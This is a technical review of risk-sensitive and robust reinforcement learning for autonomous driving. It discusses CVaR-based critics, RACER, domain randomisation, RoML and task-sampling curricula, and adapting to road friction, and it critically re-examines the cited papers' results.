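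The reward probably explains this, because it subtracted exactly 1 point for every infraction, whether the car drifted over the centre line or ran into another vehicle. Replacing fifty lane violations with fifty collisions would leave the return and all its quantiles unchanged, so no risk measure could treat a collision as worse than a lane violation. The agent ended up with almost the same number of infractions in a different mix. It may have stayed in its lane where the other version would have swerved, though the results don't show who hit whom.

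### RACER and the cost of not knowing

A critic can also be wrong because it lacks experience, and most of these methods do not represent that separately. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) addresses this problem for a car that learns by driving in the real world, where every crash during training does damage. It combines a policy trained to maximise CVaR, a group of critics with fixed bins, and limits on speed that loosen over time.

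RACER trains its critics separately so that their disagreement indicates an unfamiliar situation, as it did for Hoel's truck. It averages the critics' distributions into one and takes the CVaR of the result, rather than checking for disagreement in a separate step. If four of five critics predict a certain return of 8, and the fifth assigns equal probability to 8 and −37, the combined distribution has a 10% chance of −37, as at the junction. Its CVaR at α = 10% is therefore −37, whereas the average of the five critics' separate CVaRs is only −1. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the CVaR of the mixture is never higher than the average of the separate CVaRs, so disagreement can only make the policy more cautious.

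The speed limit works on the same principle. The car starts slowly, and the program raises the limit only while doing so improves the predicted CVaR. Training spreads out the critics' predictions for actions beyond the current limit, to keep them uncertain at speeds the car has never driven.

They compared RACER with SAC, which maximises the average, on a one-tenth-scale rally car learning a figure-eight course outdoors:

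| | SAC | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 metres per second | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time (seconds) | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Final speed (metres per second) | 2.92 | 3.32 |

RACER ended up 14% faster. The paper's introduction puts the reduction in failures at more than half, but by this table it is exactly half, and a difference of two failures could easily be luck. The simulated tests are stronger evidence. They cover five training runs per method, and count how often an off-road car rolled over during 250,000 steps:

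| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| CVaR with a Gaussian critic | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER without lack of knowledge | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |

CVaR with binned critics accounts for most of the improvement, and the two additions reduce rollovers further. The Gaussian version did badly, but its training was also unstable, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the bell curve.

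Driving was faster here at α = 10% (in this report's notation) than in the risk-neutral setting, whereas caution reduced speed in most of the other driving tests. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a network trained on fewer crashes can use more of its capacity to learn to drive. Speed still dropped sharply at α = 5% and below.

In one simulated rollover, the average prediction stayed high until late, while the CVaR fell as soon as one critic detected the danger. No other critic in the group had detected it, which is a good argument for using several but also means the warning depended on one network.

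The method depends on having a safe way to begin, such as driving slowly. Stachowicz and Levine do not propose it as a safety constraint for full-size cars, and even in simulation the vehicle rolled over 69 times on flat ground.

### Ranking objectives instead of adding them up

The CARLA result suggests that the reward needs attention as well as the risk measure. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) use a critic that learns a separate return distribution for each objective instead of adding safety and comfort into one number. There are five objectives, in order of priority: safety, risk (mainly keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort. The car compares its possible actions on safety first. A lower objective can decide between two actions only if they are nearly equal on every objective above it.

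To compare actions on one objective, they take the best value that any action achieves at each quantile, and score each action by its average distance from that ideal. They call the difference between two scores quantile dominance. It looks like a comparison of whole distributions, but some algebra reduces it to less. The ideal is never below an action's own quantile, so the average distance is the mean of the ideal minus the mean of the action. The ideal then cancels when one score is subtracted from another:

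$$\text{score}(a) - \text{score}(a') = \text{mean}(a) - \text{mean}(a')$$

These are means of returns that the program has already rescaled by their spread. The measure therefore gives no extra weight to the tail.

They trained the car on junctions without traffic lights in CARLA and tested it on three it had not seen. The collision rates, averaged over three training runs, were:

| How the car chose actions | Half density | Three-quarters | Full density |
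|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted reward, by its mean | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% |
| Ranked objectives, by CVaR | 44.8% | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Ranked objectives, quantile dominance, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7% | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| Ranked objectives, quantile dominance, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% |

The CVaR version collided most at every density. Abouelazm and colleagues blame this on reducing a distribution to a single number, but quantile dominance does that too. A more likely reason is noise, because CVaR uses only the lowest few quantiles, which are the hardest to learn, while a mean uses all of them. They tested CVaR only with the looser tolerance, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

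The tolerance affects how likely a crash must be before the car treats one action as less safe than another. Suppose two actions differ only in that one has a probability p of crashing, and the program rescales by the spread of both actions' quantiles together. The difference in their scores is then about √(2p). With a tolerance of 0.4, the car treats the two as equally safe whenever p is below about 8%, and with a tolerance of 0.2, whenever it is below about 2%. The second objective may still separate them, but if it doesn't, the car chooses by lane keeping or progress. This would help explain why the tighter tolerance reduced collisions so much. It also means that ranking safety first doesn't make the car respond to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash.

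### Checking the learned distribution against real outcomes

All these methods assume that the critic's distribution resembles what would actually happen. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested this assumption on three small video games. He looked for states where the critic's quantiles show a trade-off in risk between the two best actions, with neither action better at every quantile. He measured the trade-off as the average gap between the two actions' quantiles minus the difference between their means. For going and waiting at the junction, the gap is 40 at the lowest quantile and 5 at the other nine, an average of 8.5. The means differ by 0.5, so the trade-off is 8.

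He then restarted the game from each such state 2,000 times per action and compared the real returns with the prediction. For the agents with fixed quantiles, the tests refuted 66% to 84% of the strongest predicted trade-offs, depending on the game, and confirmed none in the 735 states. Across all three types of distributional critic, the share refuted ranged from 40% to 95%. The correlation between predicted and real trade-offs was close to zero. When he randomly shuffled the predictions among the states, the tests refuted 81% of the strongest, compared with 79% without shuffling, so the critics were no better than chance at locating risk.

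An audit that confirms nothing might be broken, so Prasad tested it on a game with known risks. At each step, the player either takes a certain half point or gambles on a coin toss with the same average payoff, and can see the size of the gamble. In this game, the audit confirmed 97% of the predicted trade-offs, and choosing by CVaR picked the safer action at least 99% of the time. So distributional critics can learn real risk when it is frequent and visible.

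In the ordinary games, acting on the critic's CVaR ranged from helpful to significantly worse than chance. Using several critics, training with a risk-sensitive objective and recalibrating the predictions did not fix the problem. These results seem to conflict with RACER's, but the two tests differ. RACER's groups of critics reduced rollovers over a whole training run, while Prasad checked individual predictions. The games also contain few real trade-offs between the best two actions, so his main finding is that critics predict risks that do not exist. Traffic has many real risks, and the refutation rates may not carry over to driving, but the same test would work in any driving simulator that can restart from a saved state.

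### Too few crashes to estimate the tail

A car will be needlessly cautious if it learns to expect risks that don't exist. Failing to learn about real risks is worse, and neither the games nor the coin-toss control tests for this, because a coin toss goes wrong half the time, while a crash may happen once in a thousand attempts.

Part of the problem is resolution. In a critic with 200 quantiles, each represents 0.5% of the outcomes, and the lowest marks the 0.25% level. If a manoeuvre crashes once in a thousand times, the crashes lie below that level, and all 200 quantiles can settle on ordinary returns however much data there is. Bins avoid this because a bin can hold any probability, but the network still has to learn a probability of 0.1% from very few examples. The risk becomes easier to detect as it develops. A second before impact, the chance of a crash may be 50%, which any of the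 critics could represent, but the car may no longer have room to brake.

The other part is sampling. After 1,000 attempts at a manoeuvre that crashes once in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that the data contain no crash at all. The critic will then predict a harmless tail. If the car can choose among ten equally dangerous manoeuvres and has tried each 1,000 times, there is a 99% chance that at least one has no recorded crash. A policy that picks the highest CVaR will choose such a manoeuvre, so it favours actions whose danger the critic has underestimated. These errors are small for frequent outcomes, but with a rare crash the critic can miss the outcome entirely.

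Continued training corrects the mistake, since the car repeats the manoeuvre until it crashes. In a simulator, the only loss is time. A group of critics helps if at least one of them has learned from a similar crash elsewhere, as in RACER's rollover. If none of the data contain a crash, nothing in them makes the critics' estimates differ, and the CVaR of their mixture will show as little risk as the CVaR of each critic alone.

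## Training on the hardest roads

If one training drive in a hundred is icy, the network gets little practice on ice, whichever risk measure it uses. In a simulator, the program can choose the road condition before each drive, so it can supply more of the roads where the policy does badly. The simplest approach is to vary conditions at random, without checking how well the policy performs on them.

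### Domain randomisation still maximises an average

Domain randomisation redraws the simulator's physical settings for every episode. Niu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *DR2L*, give its objective, which in terms of the road condition τ is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\tau]\,\big]$$

The inner average covers repeated drives on one road, and the outer average covers the roads the simulator draws from the distribution p. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same objective for vehicle powertrains. It notes that the objective measures a policy's average return over a family of simulators rather than its return in any single one. Good results on some roads can therefore offset disastrous ones on others.

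Randomisation changes how much each road counts. In the three-road example, a simulator that draws dry, wet and icy roads equally often gives policy A an average of −7.3 and policy B an average of 7.3. B scores higher only because the designer has replaced one set of odds with another. If the simulator instead draws the friction coefficient uniformly between 0.1 and 0.8, about 14% of episodes have friction below 0.2. Raising the upper limit to 1.0 adds only roads with excellent grip, but it gives ice less weight by cutting that share to 11%.

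Randomising several settings at once makes bad combinations rare again. If grip, visibility and traffic density vary independently, only one episode in 1,000 falls in the worst tenth for all three.

A wider range also tends to make a policy more cautious everywhere. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) compared four levels of friction randomisation, including none, over 20 laps each. With more randomisation, lap times tended to rise and the car strayed less from the track. The researchers used the lowest nonzero level in their later experiments. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained on widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe across that range. It recommends measuring the important properties first and randomising what remains uncertain, and warns that randomisation does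 not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions.

### Widening the range as the car improves

Niu and colleagues applied automatic domain randomisation to driving. The program adjusts the range of conditions according to the car's performance. The car drives 200 metres along a simulated five-lane motorway, surrounded by eight others that keep to their lanes and hold a constant speed. Only the cars' starting speeds vary between runs.

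Each speed has its own range. In about half of the draws, the program picks every speed from within its range and trains the car. In the other half, it sets one speed to the edge of its range and records the reward. After ten such results, it moves that edge outwards if their average is above an upper threshold, or back by half as much if the average is below a lower threshold. The traffic therefore gets harder until the car can only just cope.

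They compared this with training on fixed ranges, which they took from early, middle and late stages of the same process:

| Training traffic | Speed in easy traffic (m/s) | Speed in medium traffic | Speed in hard traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9.95 | 10.00 (collided) | 10.00 (collided) |
| Medium | 10.01 | 9.31 | 8.86 (collided) |
| Hard | 18.89 | 19.07 | 18.89 |
| Widening range | 21.07 | 20.64 | 19.82 |

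Niu and colleagues conclude that their car drove faster and more safely than the others. But the car trained only on hard traffic also avoided collisions in all three tests, so the widening range made their car 5% to 12% faster but no safer. The paper also reports collisions only as pass or fail, so it is hard to tell how often each car would crash.

Gradual widening is a sensible way to teach, but it has a drawback for safety on every road. If the car did badly on ice, this rule would narrow the range and drop the iciest roads from training. They would return only if the car improved on slightly less slippery ones.

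### Ranking roads instead of drives

Greenberg and colleagues (2023) take the opposite approach and concentrate training on the roads where the policy does worst. Their objective is CVaR over roads.

They proved that the gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,h_t)\;\Big|\;\tau\in\Omega_\alpha\Big]$$

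Here Ω_α is the set of worst roads, h is the history from which the policy infers the road condition, and b is a baseline. The formula is the ordinary policy gradient, restricted to drives on the worst roads. Unlike the gradient for the worst drives, it stays unbiased with any baseline that does not depend on the action chosen, including a critic's estimate.

When a program ranks single drives, only the quantile works as a baseline, because when a bad drive becomes less likely, another has to take its place among the worst. When the program ranks roads, nothing has to be replaced, because a policy changes how a car drives on a road but not how often that road occurs, so ice makes up 1% of drives before and after every update.

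The set of worst roads can still change. If the car improves on ice, some icy roads may leave the set and some wet ones may enter it. The roads that leave and those that replace them have average returns at the quantile when they switch, so a small exchange does not affect the gradient. This step of the proof assumes that average returns vary continuously across conditions.

The baseline then cancels as usual, because the probabilities of all possible drives on a given road add up to one and the formula includes every drive on that road, good or bad. Suppose the worst roads are icy and most drives on them involve tailgating. The program also trains on the icy drives where the car left more room, and reinforces them if they went better. A program that kept only the worst drives might never train on them.

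### From CVaR-ML to RoML

Greenberg and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called CVaR Meta Learning (CVaR-ML). In each round, it draws a batch of roads, drives on each one, ranks the roads by average return and keeps only the drives from the worst fraction α of roads. It passes these drives to an existing meta-reinforcement learning algorithm, which updates the policy as usual. CVaR-ML only filters the data, so it works with any such algorithm.

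With α at 5%, the program discards 19 out of 20 roads. The theorem assumes that each road's true average return is known, but in the experiments the program ranked each road by one short sequence of drives. It is therefore more likely to keep a road whose drives went badly by chance, which brings back some of the bias that the theorem removes.

Robust Meta RL (RoML) trains the policy on every drive but changes which road conditions it samples, using the same kind of cross-entropy sampler as CeSoR. To update the sampler, it weights each road by its original probability divided by its current one, and uses these weights to estimate the α-quantile of the returns. It then refits the sampler, with the same weights, to the roads with returns at or below that quantile, or to the worst fifth of the batch if that gives a higher cutoff.

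Suppose α is 10% and the policy is A from the three-road example. The sampler currently draws 20% icy roads, 60% wet ones and 20% dry ones. In a batch of 100, each icy road has a weight of 0.05, each wet one 0.15 and each dry one 4.5. The weighted totals are 1 for icy roads, 9 for wet ones and 90 for dry ones, which restores the original shares.

The worst fifth of this batch contains only icy roads, with returns of −40. But the weighted 10% quantile is 8, the return on wet roads, so the threshold is 8. The program refits the sampler to icy and wet roads in the ratio 1 to 9. The imaginary opponent in the earlier account of CVaR chose the same odds, and policy A's average return under them is its CVaR, 3.2. Without the weighted quantile, the program would have refitted the sampler to ice alone and trained only for the worst road.

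The sampler would now draw no dry roads, which is a good reason to draw part of each batch using the original odds, as CeSoR does. Unlike CeSoR, RoML doesn't weight the drives when it updates the policy. It maximises the average return over the roads it draws, which equals the CVaR only if those roads match the worst fraction.

### The bridge and the robots

Greenberg and colleagues first tested both methods on the slippery bridge, with α at 1%. The agent makes four trips in the same weather and loses points for the time it takes. It can cross the bridge or take a longer route that avoids it. Rain affects the agent only on the bridge, where a fall means it can't reach the target on that trip.

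VariBAD, an existing meta-reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises average return, learned to cross the bridge and occasionally fell. The agents trained with CVaR-ML and RoML took the long way round and had higher CVaR. RoML's average return was also competitive, and it learned much faster than CVaR-ML. Once its agent stopped using the bridge, rain no longer affected the return, and the sampler gradually moved back towards the original weather distribution.

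The agent can only learn about the weather by stepping onto the bridge, so it always takes the long way, even in fine weather, when it could in principle cross. This kind of extra caution is acceptable under the statement about road profiles.

The larger tests used simulated bodies that learn to run or walk. The tasks differed in target speed or location, the body's mass (from half to double), or several physical properties at once. Greenberg and colleagues set α to 5%, trained each method 30 times and tested it on 1,000 tasks. They added RoML to VariBAD in 12 environments and to a second algorithm, PEARL, in six of them.

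RoML raised the average over the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 comparisons. It also raised the overall average in five of them. These are some of the results:

| Environment and original algorithm | Worst 5%, original | Worst 5%, with RoML | Average, original | Average, with RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mass varies (VariBAD) | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Cheetah, mass varies (PEARL) | 1,115 | 1,186 | 1,726 | 1,553 |
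| Cheetah, body varies (VariBAD) | 835 | 935 | 1,616 | 1,582 |
| Cheetah, ten properties vary (PEARL) | 1,140 | 1,141 | 1,843 | 1,783 |

RoML improved both measures in the first row, but in the second it lowered average return by 173 points while raising return on the worst tasks by 71. The one-point gain in the last row is far smaller than the standard deviation, so it isn't evidence of an improvement. Still, a method with no effect would be very unlikely to come out ahead all 18 times, as RoML did without changing the original algorithms' settings.

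CVaR-ML failed in every cheetah environment. With varying mass, it scored 38 on the worst 5% of tasks and only 113 on average, so the cheetah hardly learned to run. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that discarding most of each batch left too little data for each update. The noisy ranking of tasks may also have contributed.

They also tried a simpler sampler, which drew 100 tasks at the start and trained on the worst 5% from then on. In three of the four environments tested, it did worse on the hardest tasks than ordinary VariBAD. Training a car on a fixed library of difficult scenarios could have the same problem, because the scenarios that are difficult for an untrained policy may not be the ones that are difficult later.

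None of these experiments involved a car, so they give no direct evidence about driving.

### When the sampler misses hard roads

To use RoML, designers have to know how often each condition occurs, because the weights depend on the original probabilities. If they underestimate how often roads are icy, the program estimates the quantile for the wrong mix of roads.

Like CeSoR, it needs some control over training conditions, but a company that tests on public roads cannot set how much grip the road has.

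The sampler's mathematical form is another limitation. Greenberg and colleagues warn that a distribution with a single peak can concentrate only on hard tasks near that peak. In most of the robot tests, the sampler used one number for each property, which could make either high or low values more likely.

Suppose a car has two separate weaknesses, icy roads with little traffic and dry roads with dense traffic. Hard roads then lie at both ends of the grip and traffic scales. If both weaknesses are equally common and equally severe, and the sampler has this form, the best fit is no tilt on either scale. The program would draw roads uniformly, as if it had found no hard ones. A more flexible distribution could represent both clusters, but fitting it would take more data.

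Even with a perfect sampler, the objective still overlooks rare crashes on ordinary roads, like those of policy C.

### Opponents, teachers and regret

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, analyse methods that, like CVaR-ML, train on the worst tasks in each batch. They treat this training as a game in which one player selects the worst fraction of tasks for the current model and the other adjusts the model to those tasks. They prove that an equilibrium exists, but finding the global one is computationally intractable in general, so they aim for a local equilibrium. Training can therefore settle on a policy that looks best only in comparison with similar policies.

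Lv and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of estimating the quantile from a small batch. If 1% of roads are icy, a batch of 20 contains no icy roads about 82% of the time, and the worst roads in it are then only wet. They use more accurate quantile estimators and report better robustness.

An opponent can also interfere during the drive. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), two learned policies take turns at full control of a vehicle. One is trained to drive well and the other to cause a disaster. The first avoids actions for which a group of critics give differing value estimates, and the second seeks them out. The opponent gets full control during its turns because a single risky action may not endanger the vehicle. This method produces dangerous situations quickly, but they differ from those a car faces on ice.

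An opponent that simply looks for the lowest return has another problem, because it may pick roads on which no policy can do well. Regret avoids this. It is the difference between the best return any policy could achieve on a road and the return of the current policy. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) gives the goal of regret-based training, which is to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

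$$\min_\pi \max_\tau \Big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\tau,\pi^*_\tau]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid\tau,\pi]\Big)$$

Here π*_τ is the best policy for road τ. The three-road example shows how this differs from looking for the lowest return, if the list again includes the flooded underpass and the best possible returns are as follows:

| Road | Best possible return | Return of A | Regret of A | Return of B | Regret of B |
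|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Wet | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Icy | 5 | −40 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Flooded underpass | −100 | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

A program that selects the road with the lowest return would train both policies in the underpass, where neither can improve. If it selected the road with the highest regret instead, it would train A on ice, which is clearly better, but it would train B on dry roads, where the car loses a point by driving slightly too slowly. Regret measures room for improvement, and it counts a point lost to caution the same as a point lost to a crash. It also doesn't show that the underpass is dangerous, because the best policy has zero regret there even though it is still unsafe.

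Researchers call this approach unsupervised environment design. A "teacher" program chooses the conditions and a "student" learns to handle them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that domain randomisation is the special case in which the teacher assigns every condition the same value and so picks at random. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) applies the approach to driving. Its teacher represents each traffic scenario as a graph and aims to build the simplest scenarios that the driving policy cannot yet solve.

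Nobody knows the best possible return on most roads, so the teacher has to estimate regret. One common estimate uses the size of the critic's errors, on the theory that a policy has most to learn where results differ from what the critic predicted. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites evidence that such estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse and then correlate poorly with success rates. The teacher can instead choose scenarios that the policy solves only some of the time. This may speed up learning, but it is a poor way to find rare crashes. If a car gets through 999 of 1,000 icy drives, the teacher would treat ice as nearly mastered and move on to other scenarios.

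Greenberg and colleagues included one regret-based method, PAIRED, in their robot tests. It scored 438 on the worst 5% of tasks when the cheetah's mass varied, far below VariBAD's 1,072. They used PAIRED's published settings and did not design it for their tasks, so the result is weak evidence about regret-based methods in general.

### Predicting which roads are hard

All these methods learn how hard a road is by driving on it, which is slow in a detailed simulator. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) introduced MPTS, which trains a second, smaller model to predict the policy's results from the simulator's settings. The program draws many candidate conditions, predicts the return on each, and drives only on those with the lowest predicted returns. If it keeps 20 out of 160 candidates, it trains on roughly the worst eighth without driving on the other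 140.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast and Robust* that selecting the hardest conditions for training can fail when the pool of candidates is large. With eight candidates for each one selected, performance in a walking task fell sharply because nearly all the selected conditions came from one narrow range. They proved that if there is a single hardest condition, a larger pool makes this crowding more likely. For example, a car trained this way might drive only at night on similarly icy roads.

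Their remedy, PDTS, scores a whole batch at once, adding the predicted difficulty of its conditions to a measure of how far apart they are. This allowed them to draw 64 candidates for each one selected. They compared PDTS with RoML on two of the cheetah environments, using PEARL as the underlying algorithm. These are the averages over the worst 5% of tasks:

| Method | Body varies | Mass varies |
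|---|---|---|
| PEARL alone | 847 | 1,118 |
| RoML | 855 | 1,197 |
| MPTS | 945 | 1,209 |
| PDTS | 993 | 1,296 |

For driving, the designers would have to decide how to measure the difference between two roads. The coefficient of friction differs by less than 1 between ice and dry asphalt, while speed limits can differ by 100 km/h or more. Without rescaling, a batch would count as diverse if it had many different speed limits, almost regardless of friction.

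Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) identify a different weakness in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*. The predictions describe the policy before its latest update, but the program uses them to choose roads for the updated policy. If the update improved the car's driving on ice, wet roads may now be harder than icy ones, but the program still sends the car to ice. Wen, Tao and colleagues show that this lag adds an error that more data cannot remove. Their model takes the latest results as input and predicts how hard each task will be after the update.

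They compared several ways of choosing training tasks over ten runs. The figures are average returns on the worst 10% of tasks:

| Choice of training tasks | Lunar lander | Two-legged walker | Reaching arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 185.5 | −34.2 | −31.1 |
| Run every task, keep the worst | 96.8 | −26.0 | −26.5 |
| Predicted hardest (MPTS) | 251.8 | −27.9 | −33.2 |
| Predicted hardest after the update | 265.8 | −1.5 | −27.8 |

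Correcting for the lag gave better results than MPTS in all three tasks, most clearly on the walker. On the lunar lander, training on the worst tasks in each batch scored lower than choosing tasks at random, even though the score counts only the worst tasks. Both standard errors are above 30, so the difference isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with CVaR-ML's failure on the cheetahs. On the walker, Wen and colleagues measured a running time only 8% longer than with random choice.

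Neither group tested its method on a car. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions rely on difficulty changing smoothly with the simulator's settings. Driving can break this assumption. A car that takes a bend of 60 metres radius at 15 metres per second needs a friction coefficient of about 0.38, so it gets round at 0.40 and slides off at 0.36. A model fitted to a few drives at 0.5 and a few at 0.2 can only estimate where between them the crashes begin. If the estimate is too low, the program will classify some of the roads where the car crashes as easy and leave them out of training.

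## Adapting to friction, weather and unfamiliar roads

Training on hard roads gives a policy practice on ice, but during a drive the car still has to choose a speed, and the right speed depends on grip. If it brakes as hard as the surface allows, its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Leaving out reaction time, this gives:

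| Friction coefficient μ | Stopping distance from 25 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (dry asphalt) | 40 m | 25 m/s |
| 0.5 | 64 m | 20 m/s |
| 0.2 | 159 m | 13 m/s |
| 0.1 (ice) | 319 m | 9 m/s |

Suppose a car can see 40 metres ahead and cannot tell dry asphalt from ice. At 25 metres per second it can stop in time on dry asphalt, but on ice it would reach an obstacle at the edge of its view still travelling at 23 metres per second. At 9 metres per second it can stop in time on both surfaces, but a 10 km drive takes 19 minutes instead of 7. If 1% of drives are on ice, the other 99% take nearly three times as long as necessary. Any speed in between is too fast for ice and needlessly slow for dry roads.

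Greenberg and colleagues accepted some unnecessary caution, but few people would accept a car that drives at 32 km/h on a clear main road. Designers can avoid this by giving the policy a measurement of the road condition, letting it infer the grip from how the car responds, or giving it a view of the road ahead.

### Giving the policy a measurement

*VLM-CASE* (2026) shows how much a correct measurement can help. It uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next few seconds from a mathematical model of the car, rather than reinforcement learning. The experiment compared three controllers on dry, wet and snowy roads with no car ahead. One received the surface type and lowered its value of μ to 0.2 for snow.

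All three controllers finished every run on dry and wet roads. On snow, the two without the information finished only 6 of their 18 runs. They completed the route at the lowest speed on each map and slid out of the lane at every higher one. The informed controller slowed before each bend, averaged 44 km/h and completed the route at every speed setting.

The failing controllers still had a smaller average distance from the lane centre, 0.05 metres against 0.20. A run ended as soon as the car left its lane, so their average mostly covers the easy driving before they slid off.

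The benefit depends on measuring μ accurately, and errors matter far more on slippery roads. If the car estimates μ at 0.8 and the true value is 0.75, it needs about 42 metres to stop instead of 40. With the same error of 0.05 on a slippery road, where the estimate is 0.1 and the true value is 0.05, it needs 637 metres instead of 319. A cautious designer would therefore plan for the low end of the plausible range, even though the car would then drive more slowly. Training should also include realistic measurement errors, because a policy trained only on correct values is unlikely to learn to allow for wrong ones.

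### SceneFactory's wet roads

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reinforcement learning with a measured road condition. Its simulator builds roads from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic recordings from the driverless-car company Waymo. The simulated vehicles have suspension, wheels and tyre contact, and up to 16 share each scene. A separate model calculates the friction coefficient at 50 km/h from the type of asphalt and the depth of water on it.

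They trained two policies. The friction-aware policy trained with 10% of its simulated worlds set to wet, and its input included the water depth and asphalt type. The friction-blind policy trained only on dry asphalt. Both then drove 624 vehicles through 64 scenes that neither had trained on:

| Surface | Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Braking demand (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, μ = 1.1 | Aware | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 |
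| | Blind | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 |
| Moderately wet, μ = 0.86 | Aware | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 |
| | Blind | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 |
| Near-zero friction, μ = 0.001 | Aware | 8.2% | 0.6% | 0.93 |
| | Blind | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 |

The paper's abstract highlights the drop in braking demand on wet roads from 58.7 to 27.8. But the collision rates of 5.9% and 6.3% correspond to about 37 and 39 vehicles, and the success rates differ by about one vehicle. Zhu and colleagues call the lack of improvement in success a negative result and attribute it to too little training on wet roads and a coarse measure of performance.

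Braking demand here is the deceleration a car would need to avoid hitting a neighbour, calculated as the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. The averages use each vehicle's highest value during the episode. At μ = 0.86, tyres can provide at most about 8.4 metres per second squared, so both wet-road averages are far beyond what any car could achieve.

The formula gives very large values for very small gaps. A car one centimetre from another and closing at 5 metres per second scores 1,250. About fifteen such vehicles among the 624 would account for the entire difference on wet roads. Test runs continued after collisions, which makes extreme values more likely. The result could therefore reflect generally gentler driving or a handful of very close encounters, and it is impossible to tell which from an average.

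The aware policy showed some sign of adaptation, because its braking demand fell on the wet road while the blind policy's rose. But the paper's text reports no gap between them on dry road, where its table shows 37.1 against 50.2. The policies also differed in two ways, since the aware policy was both trained on wet roads and given information about the water. Testing a third policy, trained on wet roads without that information, would show which difference mattered.

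It is also unclear whether the aware policy ever trained with reduced grip. According to one appendix, the simulator sets friction separately for each vehicle's wheels. According to another, all the worlds share one ground surface, and friction differences reach the policy only through its input. If the second description applied during training, the policy learned to react to a "wet" label on roads that were no more slippery than the rest.

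The test conditions leave out most dangerous surfaces. In this friction model, ordinary asphalt under half a millimetre of water has a coefficient of 0.86, slightly better than the usual figure for dry asphalt, while a full millimetre removes practically all grip. At a coefficient of 0.001, a car starting from a standstill could cover only about 12 metres in the 50-second episode, whatever its policy, so the low braking demand in the last two rows comes from cars that can hardly move. The experiment gives weak evidence of gentler driving in the wet, no evidence of fewer crashes, and no information about snow or ice.

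In another experiment, which had a much clearer result, they trained one policy with a simplified vehicle model, common in fast simulators, in which the tyres never slip sideways. The policy reached its goal every time in that simulator but only 47.3% of the time with the full vehicle physics, even on dry roads. To adapt to poor grip, a policy first needs training in a simulator where the tyres can lose grip.

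### Inferring grip from the car's response

A policy that receives no measurement of grip can compare its commands with the car's response, as Greenberg and colleagues' agents did on the slippery bridge. But as Ojala pointed out, gentle driving reveals little about grip. A car on ice can decelerate at up to about 1 metre per second squared, so the policy has to command harder braking than that to detect the ice. If it commands a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared for half a second, the car slows by 1 metre per second on dry asphalt and half that on ice. At 25 metres per second, the car travels about 12 metres in that half second.

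Factors other than grip can distort the policy's estimate of it. A 6% uphill slope adds about 0.6 metres per second squared to the deceleration, so a policy that ignored the slope would overestimate the grip, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) tested policies that could not infer the grip, using a one-eighth-scale car on a 17-metre L-shaped track. In simulation, the study multiplied the friction in each training episode by a random factor with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%. With more randomisation, the car was slower but strayed less. When the study also randomised the car's mass, weight distribution and other properties, the car was slower and strayed more than when it randomised only friction.

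The researchers attribute this to the policy's lack of memory. It receives the car's speed and wheel speed at a single moment, which indicates whether the tyres are slipping, but calculating how much acceleration that slip produced requires readings from at least two moments. The policy therefore cannot identify which version of the car it is driving, and has to drive in a way that is tolerable for all of them. This is the same problem as the car with one speed for ice and dry asphalt, on a much smaller scale. Even at the highest setting, friction stayed within 20% of its measured value in about 95% of episodes, whereas ice has an eighth of the grip of dry asphalt.

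*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a policy that estimates grip while the car drifts, or takes bends in a controlled slide. The policy adjusts both the curve the car tries to follow and the friction coefficient used to calculate a steady slide. Drifting makes grip easier to estimate because the tyres are already at their limit, where an ordinary car should spend almost no time.

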